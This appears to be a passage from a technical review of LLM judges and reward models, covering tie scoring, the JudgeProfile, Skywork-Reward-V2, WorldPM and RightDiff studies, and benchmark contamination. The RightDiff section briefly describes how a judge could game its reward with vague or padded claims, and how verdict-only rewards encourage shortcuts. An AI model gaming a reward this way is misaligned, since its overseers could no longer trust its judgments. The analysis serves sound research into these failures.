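Gemini's score on novelty rose from 30% to 53% when it was asked to compare the hypotheses, but almost the entire rise could have happened without it becoming any better at recognising a novel idea. If it had tied on 43% of the pairs and been right on 53% of the rest, it would have scored 0.57 × 0.53, or 30%, with ties counted as wrong. Deciding the ties by coin flip would add 21.5 points and bring the score to 52%. The 43% is an assumption, but scores far below 50% are hard to explain without many ties.

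Scalar reward models almost never tie, because their scores have many decimal places. Counting ties as errors therefore penalises the prompted judges and leaves the trained models untouched. Measured against o4-mini Deep Research's separate ratings, the biology model's average lead is 20 points. Measured against the same judge's direct comparisons it is 6, so about 70% of the apparent advantage of training disappears when the experimenter asks a different question. (This changes the answer options, so it is more than a rewording.)

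A tie can still be a fault. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie between answers of moderately different quality as lost resolution, meaning that the judge failed to detect a real difference. Experimenters can distinguish this from a preference for the worse answer by giving ties half credit or reporting them separately.

Bao and colleagues are wary of the direct comparisons because the verdicts changed significantly when they swapped the order of the hypotheses or replaced "Is A better than B?" with "Is B worse than A?". A single version of the question is indeed unreliable, but averaging over both orders and several phrasings would be better than falling back on ratings full of ties. The adjective may matter too. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), every judge that had gone through the usual training for chat models failed a basic competence check when asked which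 story was "more creative", although the versions without that training passed.

### What training teaches that a prompt does not

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, where a judge that couldn't tell human from AI writing would have scored about 50%. It chose the AI text 92.5% of the time, so it must have picked up on the difference and preferred the AI text, while the experts preferred the human text.

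In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish perception (noticing how two answers differ) from prioritization (deciding how much each difference counts). They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall. In separate requests, they also asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity or detail.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found plan A more insightful.

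The 85.9% figure slightly overstates agreement between judges, because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement was also much lower on some of the qualities that mattered most and were hard to judge, at 66.0% for a correct final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy.

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight for each quality that best predicts a judge's overall choices:

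$P(\text{A preferred}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$,

where $d_1$ is positive if A has more of the first quality and negative if B does, $w_1$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that only specificity and insight matter for the workout plans, each $d$ is 1 or −1, and $b$ is zero. A judge with a weight of 1 for specificity and 0.5 for insight would prefer A with a probability of sigmoid(−0.5), or 38%. Swap the weights and the probability is 62%, although nothing has changed in what the judge notices.

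The researchers then kept each judge's answers about the 87 qualities and learned new weights from reference labels, most of them human or AI preferences. Average agreement on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. They also fine-tuned four of the judges on the same labels, which can change how a judge perceives the qualities as well as how it prioritizes them. The table gives agreement in percent. The small training sets have 256 labels from each of the 17 data sources.

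| Judge | Prompted | New weights, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | New weights, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

For the three Qwen models, changing only the weights on the qualities achieved 62% to 72% of the gain from fine-tuning on all the labels. Most of that gain could therefore come from weighting the qualities differently. The rest may come from assessing the answers differently or combining the qualities in ways that a weighted sum can't express. This split is approximate, because a low weight can also compensate for a quality that the judge assesses badly.

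A prompt can name the qualities that matter, but it is a clumsy way to weight them. Cao and colleagues put the six most heavily weighted qualities into a rubric and compared it with learned weights for the same six. The learned weights did better for three judges and 0.07 points worse for the fourth. They also require more requests. Asking about six qualities in both orders takes 12 requests per pair, and asking about all 87 takes 174.

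This helps explain the writing results. Reddit voters, professional editors and the users of a chatbot site may all notice that one text is longer, funnier or full of clichés, but weigh these qualities differently. WQRM learned how professional editors weigh them from 1,000 edited paragraphs, which helped it judge similar edits but not predict the public's votes.

### Criteria and the pull of majority taste

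If a judge mostly lacks the right priorities, a user could state them. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* on 10,794 comparisons of chatbot answers to subjective requests. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and wrote two sets of criteria, one favouring each answer. A judge then saw the pair with one set and had to pick the answer those criteria favoured.

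In half of the tests, the criteria supported the answer the user had chosen, and in the other half they supported the rejected one. The researchers also trained customizable reward models (CRMs) to follow such criteria. The table gives accuracy in percent on topics excluded from the training data.

| Judge | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the rejected answer | Rejected answer, with some criteria replaced by opposing ones |
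|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.2 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
| CRM 4B, trained from Qwen3 4B | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 |

The prompted judges mostly followed the criteria, but they did 6 to 12 points worse when the criteria went against the user's choice. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards majority taste that the judges learned in training. Similarly, when Alloula and colleagues gave judges an unusual safety policy, most of the verdicts that should have changed did not.

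Another possible explanation is that some of the rejected answers were worse, so GPT-4o could only give weak reasons for preferring them. The CRM's score of 97.5% counts against this, since the reasons were evidently good enough for a trained model to find the right answer. But the CRM was also trained on thousands of criteria written by GPT-4o and may have learned GPT-4o's phrasing.

None of these figures measures how well a judge predicts human judgements. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both answers, so they describe the features that separate the two. A real user who asks for "a warm tone" in advance may get two warm answers, which that criterion wouldn't separate. The last column is closer to real use because some of its criteria conflict with the rest. Both prompted judges from the big laboratories lost about 20 points there.

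Jia and colleagues also trained the 4B model on the users' choices without any criteria. Agreement rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on the new topics but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on a second test set. They conclude that users have no common preference for the model to learn. But Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, matched the same users' choices 67.9% and 69.4% of the time on the two sets, also without criteria, so the users do share some taste. Fewer than 11,000 comparisons may not have been enough to learn it.

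## Tens of millions of preference pairs: Skywork-Reward-V2 and WorldPM

The website reward model learned from 20,160 votes, and Jia and colleagues had fewer than 11,000 comparisons. If a shortage of data holds trained models back, much larger training sets should bring their judgments closer to people's. Two teams tried this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models on 26 million preference pairs, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million. Both teams built general reward models, so their results are better evidence about data in general than about in-domain data.

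### How people and language models filtered the pairs

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both, and models had supplied many of the labels too. The researchers wanted to remove bad labels without paying people to check every pair, so they worked in two stages. The first stage went as follows:

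1. Language models described each pair. They noted the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from the answer, and they wrote a short guideline for judging it.
2. People labelled some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions, search engines and language models. The researchers call these the gold labels.
3. The researchers tested their current reward model on the gold pairs. They then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it had got wrong or was unsure about.
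4. Several language models labelled the new pairs and voted. Their prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs as worked examples. The next reward model learned from these labels.

The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. The number of new pairs each gold pair brought in depended on $p$, the probability the reward model gave to the gold label. It was 8 if $p$ was 0.5 or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up. For example, a gold pair with a $p$ of 0.6 brought in four new pairs, and one with a $p$ of 0.9 brought in one.

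The second stage involved no human labelling. The researchers kept a pair if the first-stage reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise used the language models to judge it. They also trained a second reward model on only the human-checked labels and used it to find other labels that conflicted with those. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of the labels the models had reversed.

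Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the gold labels over about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, that comes to roughly 100,000. The paper gives only an upper limit of 500,000, which would be less than 2% of the final training set.

The filtering removed mistakes, but also some real differences of taste. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. The language models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective and only 4% as involving creative writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

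They also found that language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. With human curation, the figures were 87% and 77%, and adding similar gold pairs as worked examples raised them to 93% and 84%. The gain from these examples is much larger than the one Omar and colleagues found with five random examples, and it fits the PrivacyAlign result that ratings of closely related items help most. But the examples came from the same gold set as the test pairs, so some may have concerned nearly the same request as the pair being labeled.

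People working without language models matched the gold labels on only 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models had helped the annotators make those labels, so the results don't show that the judges predicted human preferences better than people did.

### More pairs, with and without filtering

Liu and colleagues tested whether the quantity or the quality of data mattered more by training reward models on the pairs available after each round of the first stage. They used an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks.

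| Data available after | No filtering | Filtering by models only | Filtering by people and models | The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Round 2 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 6 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight rounds of unfiltered data added 2.2 points, while data from the same supply of pairs added 8 points when people and models filtered it together. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the starting set.

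Pooling existing datasets didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them combined. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4 on seven benchmarks, and the combined model averaged 68.9. Fein and colleagues also got worse results from their larger, loosely filtered sets of stories.

More filtered data seems to keep helping, but with diminishing returns. In a training run on the 16 million pairs, the 8B model overtook the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, after 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. The final 8B model, trained on 26 million pairs, beats that older model by about 13 points on the same six benchmarks. A 90-fold increase in data therefore added at most 13 points, or about 2 points per doubling. This estimate is rough because the two results come from different versions of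 the collection.

The curves don't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Each round added pairs chosen to fix the current model's weaknesses, so the later pairs may be more useful than the earlier ones. A better test would train on random samples of different sizes from the finished set.

In a smaller experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what the annotators were given. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since reward models trained on three comparable samples had differed by up to 0.6. The score rose by 1.1 points with the written descriptions and by 3.2 with the full instructions and tools.

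### The reward model against a vote of its annotators

Liu and colleagues then compared their 8B reward model with a combined vote of all the language models they had used for labelling, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these are far larger than the reward model. Each language model could judge a pair several times, but the expensive ones got fewer attempts.

The comparison covers seven benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first benchmark for reward models, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor. PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has one part based on human votes and another based on correct answers. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

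| Benchmark | What decides the right choice | Combined vote | 8B reward model, 26M pairs | 8B reward model, 40M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A mix of older chat benchmarks, buggy code, misleading answers and refusals | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness checks and deliberate errors | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench | Correctness checks and deliberate errors | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
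| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by chatbot users | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | Known correct answers | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | Known correct answers | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the lead of 88.6 to 86.0, but the 88.6 comes from an experimental version trained on all 40 million pairs, including those their filter had rejected, whose labels they reversed. They say they lacked the resources to check this extra data rigorously. The main model, trained on the 26 million pairs that passed the filter, averages 85.8, about the same as the vote.

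Matching the vote is still useful, because the reward model needs only one pass through each answer, while the vote needs many calls to large models. But the match is weak evidence that training on human preferences beats prompting, because the language models labelled much of the training data and settled many of the disputed pairs. The reward model was therefore partly trained to reproduce the verdicts of larger models.

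A distilled model can beat the models it learned from because their random mistakes largely cancel out over millions of pairs. Their consistent biases remain, although the gold labels may have corrected some of them. The language models had human-labelled examples in their prompts when they labelled the training data, but Liu and colleagues mention none for the benchmark vote. If the vote had no examples, part of the reward model's advantage comes from information that a developer could have put in the judges' prompts.

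### Why questions with a correct answer favour reasoning

The vote beat both reward models on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where the judge often has to solve a problem to know which answer is right. Unlike a scalar reward model, OpenAI's o3-mini can write out a calculation, trace a program step by step and check its work, and it has a setting for how much reasoning to do. The table gives accuracy on JudgeBench in percent.

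| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 8B reward model, 26M pairs | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

Higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by only about 4 on knowledge and maths. The reward model did best on knowledge, where a judge may only need to remember a fact. Coding counts for a quarter of the JudgeBench average but has few pairs. All the published coding scores are multiples of 1/42, so there are probably 42 pairs, of which the reward model got nine wrong.

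The reward model beats the vote on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which consist largely of questions with a right answer, so Liu and colleagues aren't quite right when they write that the vote falls behind mostly on subjective tasks. RM-Bench's wrong answers often differ from the right ones by a few words, and a model may be able to spot such an error without working through the problem. This could explain why the reward model does well on RM-Bench and worse on JudgeBench, but nobody has tested it.

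### A higher score is not always closer agreement with people

Of the seven benchmarks, only PPE Preference directly measures how often a judge picks the answer that users picked. It contains about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. The main reward model beat the combined vote there by 1.6 points, more than the margin of error of about 0.7 on each score. On a private set of human labels, the same model scored 81.2%, against 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues did not report the combined vote's score on that set. If its labels came from the team that made the gold labels, the reward model also had in-domain training.

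The experiment with 39 public datasets shows how much in-domain data can matter. A reward model trained only on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 61.7 across the seven benchmarks, one of the lower results. But it matched 69.4% of the votes in PPE Preference, more than any other single dataset achieved and 3.9 points more than all the datasets combined. Someone who chose training data by the average score would have rejected the best data for predicting these voters. (Both sets of votes come from the same site, so some overlap is possible.)

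RewardBench 2 measures something different. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and in five of them the judge has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, tests whether a judge scores every acceptable answer above every wrong one. Malik and colleagues decided what was right in several ways:

- **Factuality:** two language models independently checked whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers used an answer only if they agreed.
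- **Precise instructions:** a program checked whether the answer obeyed a rule such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Maths:** the researchers took the most common answer among several models as a first guess, then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applied a detailed rubric, and people checked every item.
- **Focus:** a language model slightly altered the request, which produced three answers that missed the point of the original.

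These labels are less noisy than votes, but they contain little information about taste. On this benchmark, the main 8B model scored 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 with 76.5. About 3 of its 4.6 points over Gemini come from Focus, where it scored 98.4 and Gemini scored 80.5. Gemini was 12 points better on maths, so a developer who needs a judge of mathematical answers would be wrong to choose by the average.

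High benchmark scores don't reliably lead to better chat models either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve its scores on other benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is a better predictor for at least one use, choosing the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

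### Overlap with the tests, and the age of the comparison

Some of the models' success on benchmarks could come from training data that included the test questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier Skywork dataset removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The cleaned version became the starting set for Skywork-Reward-V2.

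Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard chance matches, and found no further overlap. This is a careful check, although it can't detect reworded benchmark questions, and no outside group has repeated it.

A reward model can also score higher on a benchmark because similar models labelled its training data and the benchmark, even if it has seen none of the benchmark's items. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as nearly saturated and favourable to models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. The same concern applies to RMB, because GPT-4 supplied its ratings and GPT-4o helped label the Skywork data.

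Filtering preference pairs can't remove what the underlying language model has already learned. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have not yet been trained for chat, can write out complete test questions with their answers. It did not examine reward-model benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns of contamination, especially in Qwen2.5, the model family WorldPM is built on.

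The Skywork results depend heavily on the underlying model as well as the data. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same 26 million pairs, and the Llama version averaged 85.8 to the Qwen version's 79.3. Any leaked questions in the preference pairs probably don't explain this gap, because both models trained on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models built on Llama 3.1 did well.

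The comparison with prompted judges is also a year old, and judges have improved quickly. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o3-mini 86.2%, and both models are now old. The judges in the vote predate the GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3 models that Chi and colleagues used on websites, so Skywork's lead may not hold against current judges.

Researchers still use these reward models and benchmarks, but changes in the tests make the results hard to compare. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests the 8B Skywork model, among other judges, on following instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2 but leaves out the Ties category and sets aside 500 items for improving the judges, so its averages aren't comparable with the 84.1 above. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that trained scalar models scored highest on long answers, while many strong generative models had only middling results.

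### Fifteen million votes from StackExchange

Wang and colleagues took their training data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. For each question, they picked two answers with different net votes and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. They had first compared StackExchange, Reddit and Quora by training a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each. The StackExchange model did best on every benchmark, and matched 62.8% of the human votes in PPE, compared with 55.1% for the Reddit model and 60.2% for the Quora model.

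They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, using each pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds. Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a deliberate flaw, such as a false statement or a reply to the wrong question. Objective tests have known correct answers, and subjective tests use preferences from people or GPT-4.

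| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Improved steadily | Improved steadily | Improved steadily |
| Objective (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Slight improvement on two sets, worse on some harder ones | Improved steadily on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | No steady improvement | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

On the tests where the models improved steadily, the loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. On the subjective tests, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, and the 72B model did about as well as the 7B model.

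This counts against the claim that more preference data of any kind will close the gap with human judgement. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim about in-domain data, because technical forum readers voting on human-written answers may want different things from people chatting with a language model.

Noise in the votes can't have stopped the improvement, at least where the voters were chatbot users. The main Skywork model matched 77.3% of the votes in PPE Preference, so a model that matches little more than 60% could still improve a lot.

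### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Part of the pattern could come from measuring loss instead of agreement. Suppose a model ranks 70% of the pairs in a test correctly, and the two scores in each pair always differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every score without changing any ranking, agreement stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.95, because the loss penalizes a wrong ranking more when the scores are further apart. On a clearer test, where the model is right 90% of the time, the same change lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.35. Wider score gaps alone can therefore make a model seem to improve on tests with clear answers and get worse on noisy ones.

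Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because more data still brought no improvement after Wang and colleagues removed its effect by rescaling the scores to fit each subjective test.

WorldPM attributes this result to style. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They were right 82% of the time almost from the start when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. More data mostly improved the second figure, so the models came to depend less on length. If a test's preferences come from people or models that like long answers with headings and lists, relying less on length can lower a reward model's score even as it gets better at judging content.

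To test this, the researchers fitted

$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4$,

where $D$ is the difference between the reward model's two scores, and the four $z$ terms are the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that best predict the test's labels. This gives every reward model credit for whatever style the raters liked, so what remains is mostly a comparison of content. After the correction, the 72B model beat the 7B model on the chatbot users' votes, as the style explanation predicts.

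But the correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, a set of carefully controlled expert ratings, and more data didn't help there either. Length and formatting can't explain the lack of improvement. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that StackExchange voters and the HelpSteer2 raters also differ in other ways.

The wording of a judge's prompt may have affected whether more data seemed to help. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, then graded the picks with two automatic benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose prompt tells the judge to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose prompt only asks the judge to choose the best output from a human point of view, the 72B model did best after 0.6 million pairs. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the wording is only one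 possible cause.

### What the forum votes add to other preference data

The 15 million pairs were more useful as preparation for training on other preferences. Wang and colleagues trained a 72B model on each of three smaller datasets, once starting from the ordinary language model and once from WorldPM. The table gives accuracy in percent, after correcting for style.

| Second dataset | Approximate number of pairs | Chatbot users' votes, without → with WorldPM | Maths answers, without → with WorldPM |
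|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 |

The forum votes raised accuracy on maths by 4 to 7 points but agreement with chatbot users by only 1 to 2. They also helped less when the second dataset was larger, which suggests that the model could have learned some of the same things from that dataset.

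Wang and colleagues conclude that subjective judgement needs better annotation more than it needs larger training sets. The Skywork experiment with different annotation methods also suggests this, although its benchmarks mostly test correctness. Neither team varied the amount of in-domain data for a single subjective task. A direct test of the claim about in-domain data would be to train on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million votes from one site, then test on later votes from the same site.

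## Reward models that write out their reasoning, and trained judges outside their training data

Skywork-Reward-V2 and WorldPM are scalar reward models, so they give each answer a number and no explanation. A generative reward model also learns from labelled pairs, but it reads both answers, writes out a comparison and then gives a verdict. Writing out the comparison should help most on tests like JudgeBench, where prompted reasoning models beat the 8B Skywork model. Generative reward models also did far better than scalar ones on WritingPreferenceBench.

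### How a judge learns from its own verdicts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of judges that write out their reasoning, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first of two training stages, those built on ordinary Qwen2.5 models learned to imitate about 8,700 example judgments written by strong models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For a chat request, the judge writes weighted criteria and compares the answers on them. For maths or code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution.

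The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

$\text{advantage} = (r - \text{mean}) / \text{standard deviation}$.

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If three of eight verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

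With prompting alone, the 32B Qwen2.5 model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 89.5%. Adding instructions to write criteria and identify the kind of task raised it to 90.8%, and training the model to imitate examples before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, although the researchers call it insufficient by itself.

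The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that picks it for a good reason. The examples don't fully solve this, because the models that wrote them were given the label beforehand and had to justify it.

### RightDiff: rewarding the reasons too

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, reward the reasons as well as the verdict. Their judge works in four steps, all within one reply:

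1. It lists up to six differences between the answers, with quotations, and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the request makes them matter.
2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules, sometimes with a couple of looser principles.
3. It compares the answers on each rule separately.
4. It weighs the results and picks an answer.

The training pairs come from four public collections that cover chat, safety, maths and code. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the example judgments without access to the labels. It handled each step in a separate request, and the request to write the rules included the list of differences but not the answers. This made it harder for the model to invent rules that favoured an answer it already preferred. The researchers discarded judgments with the wrong verdict or inexact quotations.

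They used 50,000 of about 109,000 pairs to teach Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate these judgments. The partly trained model then judged each remaining pair eight times. For reinforcement learning, they took 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly two to six times, because GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong verdicts.

The reward for a judgment is

$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum s$,

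where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $K$ is the number of points in the larger model's judgment (its material differences and the rules based on them), and each $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the judge's own claims match one of those points. Another language model gives the scores. If there are four points and the judge matches two fully and one by half, a right verdict earns 2.5/4, or 0.625. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

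A judge could exploit this by making one vague claim that fits several points, or by listing every difference it can find. Each claim can therefore match only one point, and only the first $K$ claims count. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences, up from 3.3.

Rewarding only the verdict raised the 8B model's RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%. With the full reward, the scores were 86.1% and 76.1%. RM-Bench penalises judges whose verdicts are influenced by style, so the lower score supports the researchers' view that a verdict-only reward encourages shortcuts. They give no margins of error, but the 4.3-point gap between the two rewards on RM-Bench is probably too large to be chance.

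RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly test correctness. The researchers also tested agreement with people on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons. They used only pairs the annotators agreed on.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Share of the annotators' reasons found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to use the four steps, no training | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| Trained to imitate the examples | 74.5% | 68.3% |
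| The same, then rewarded for verdicts only | 75.1% | 54.1% |
| The same, then given the full reward | 77.7% | 79.6% |

Training therefore added 9.5 points over prompting in the same format, and about two thirds of that gain came from imitation. These results are in-domain because the training data included other HelpSteer3 pairs. The figures for reasons are less certain than those for agreement because another Qwen model converted the annotators' comments into the four-step format, and RightDiff had learned to write in that format from a Qwen model.

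### Newer and larger judges than RightDiff's baselines

Chen, Huang and colleagues write that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models and leading proprietary judges. This is true only of the models they compared, and the prompted judges among them all date from 2024. Those judges' scores are identical to the ones Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2025, in a table that also includes several stronger models.

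Newer prompted judges do much better. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, and its average on the two benchmarks was 8.5 points higher than RightDiff's.

| Judge | Type | In RightDiff's comparison? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | Yes | 84.2 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| RM-R1 7B (Qwen2.5) | Generative | Yes | 85.2 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
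| ArmoRM 8B | Scalar | Yes | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| RightDiff 4B | Generative | Yes | 84.8 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | Yes | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| RightDiff 8B | Generative | Yes | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | Scalar | No | 92.5 | 70.1 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | No | 88.2 | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek-distilled) | Generative | No | 90.9 | 83.9 | 87.4 |
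| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | No | 90.6 | 88.6 | 89.6 |

The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which is also missing from RightDiff's comparison, averages 94.6 on these benchmarks, so a reward model can score high without reasoning. Neither paper tests a prompted judge from 2026 on them.

RightDiff is still efficient. It learned from 55,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2, and its 8B model is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the 8B model scored 82.6% on the hard chat questions, the highest in its comparison, but 89.4% on the easy ones, lower than almost every other model.

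### Swapped answers and changed prompts

Generative reward models compare two answers in one prompt, so they can have position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1, a family of judges, partly to reduce this bias. The 22,000 training pairs contain no human preferences. For chat requests, the worse answer in each pair responds to an altered version of the request, and for maths problems it is incorrect.

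The researchers trained an 8B model in several ways and tested each version on PPE Correctness, where every pair has a known right answer. The table shows the results of swapping the answers. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changed | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 30.2% | 44.1% | about 26% |
| Trained on each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25% |
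| Trained on each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | about 24% |
| The same, but rewarded only when right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | about 27% |

Showing both orders in training made almost no difference on this test. Rewarding consistency cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order by 8 points, but about 3 of those points came from verdicts that were now wrong in both orders. Average accuracy over the two orders barely changed, from 58.8% to 58.3%.

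Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately, so it can't have position bias. It scored 53.8%, compared with 43.9%, but it also tied on 9.4% of the pairs. If ties earned half credit, its accuracy would be 58.5%, about the same as that of the versions that compare answers.

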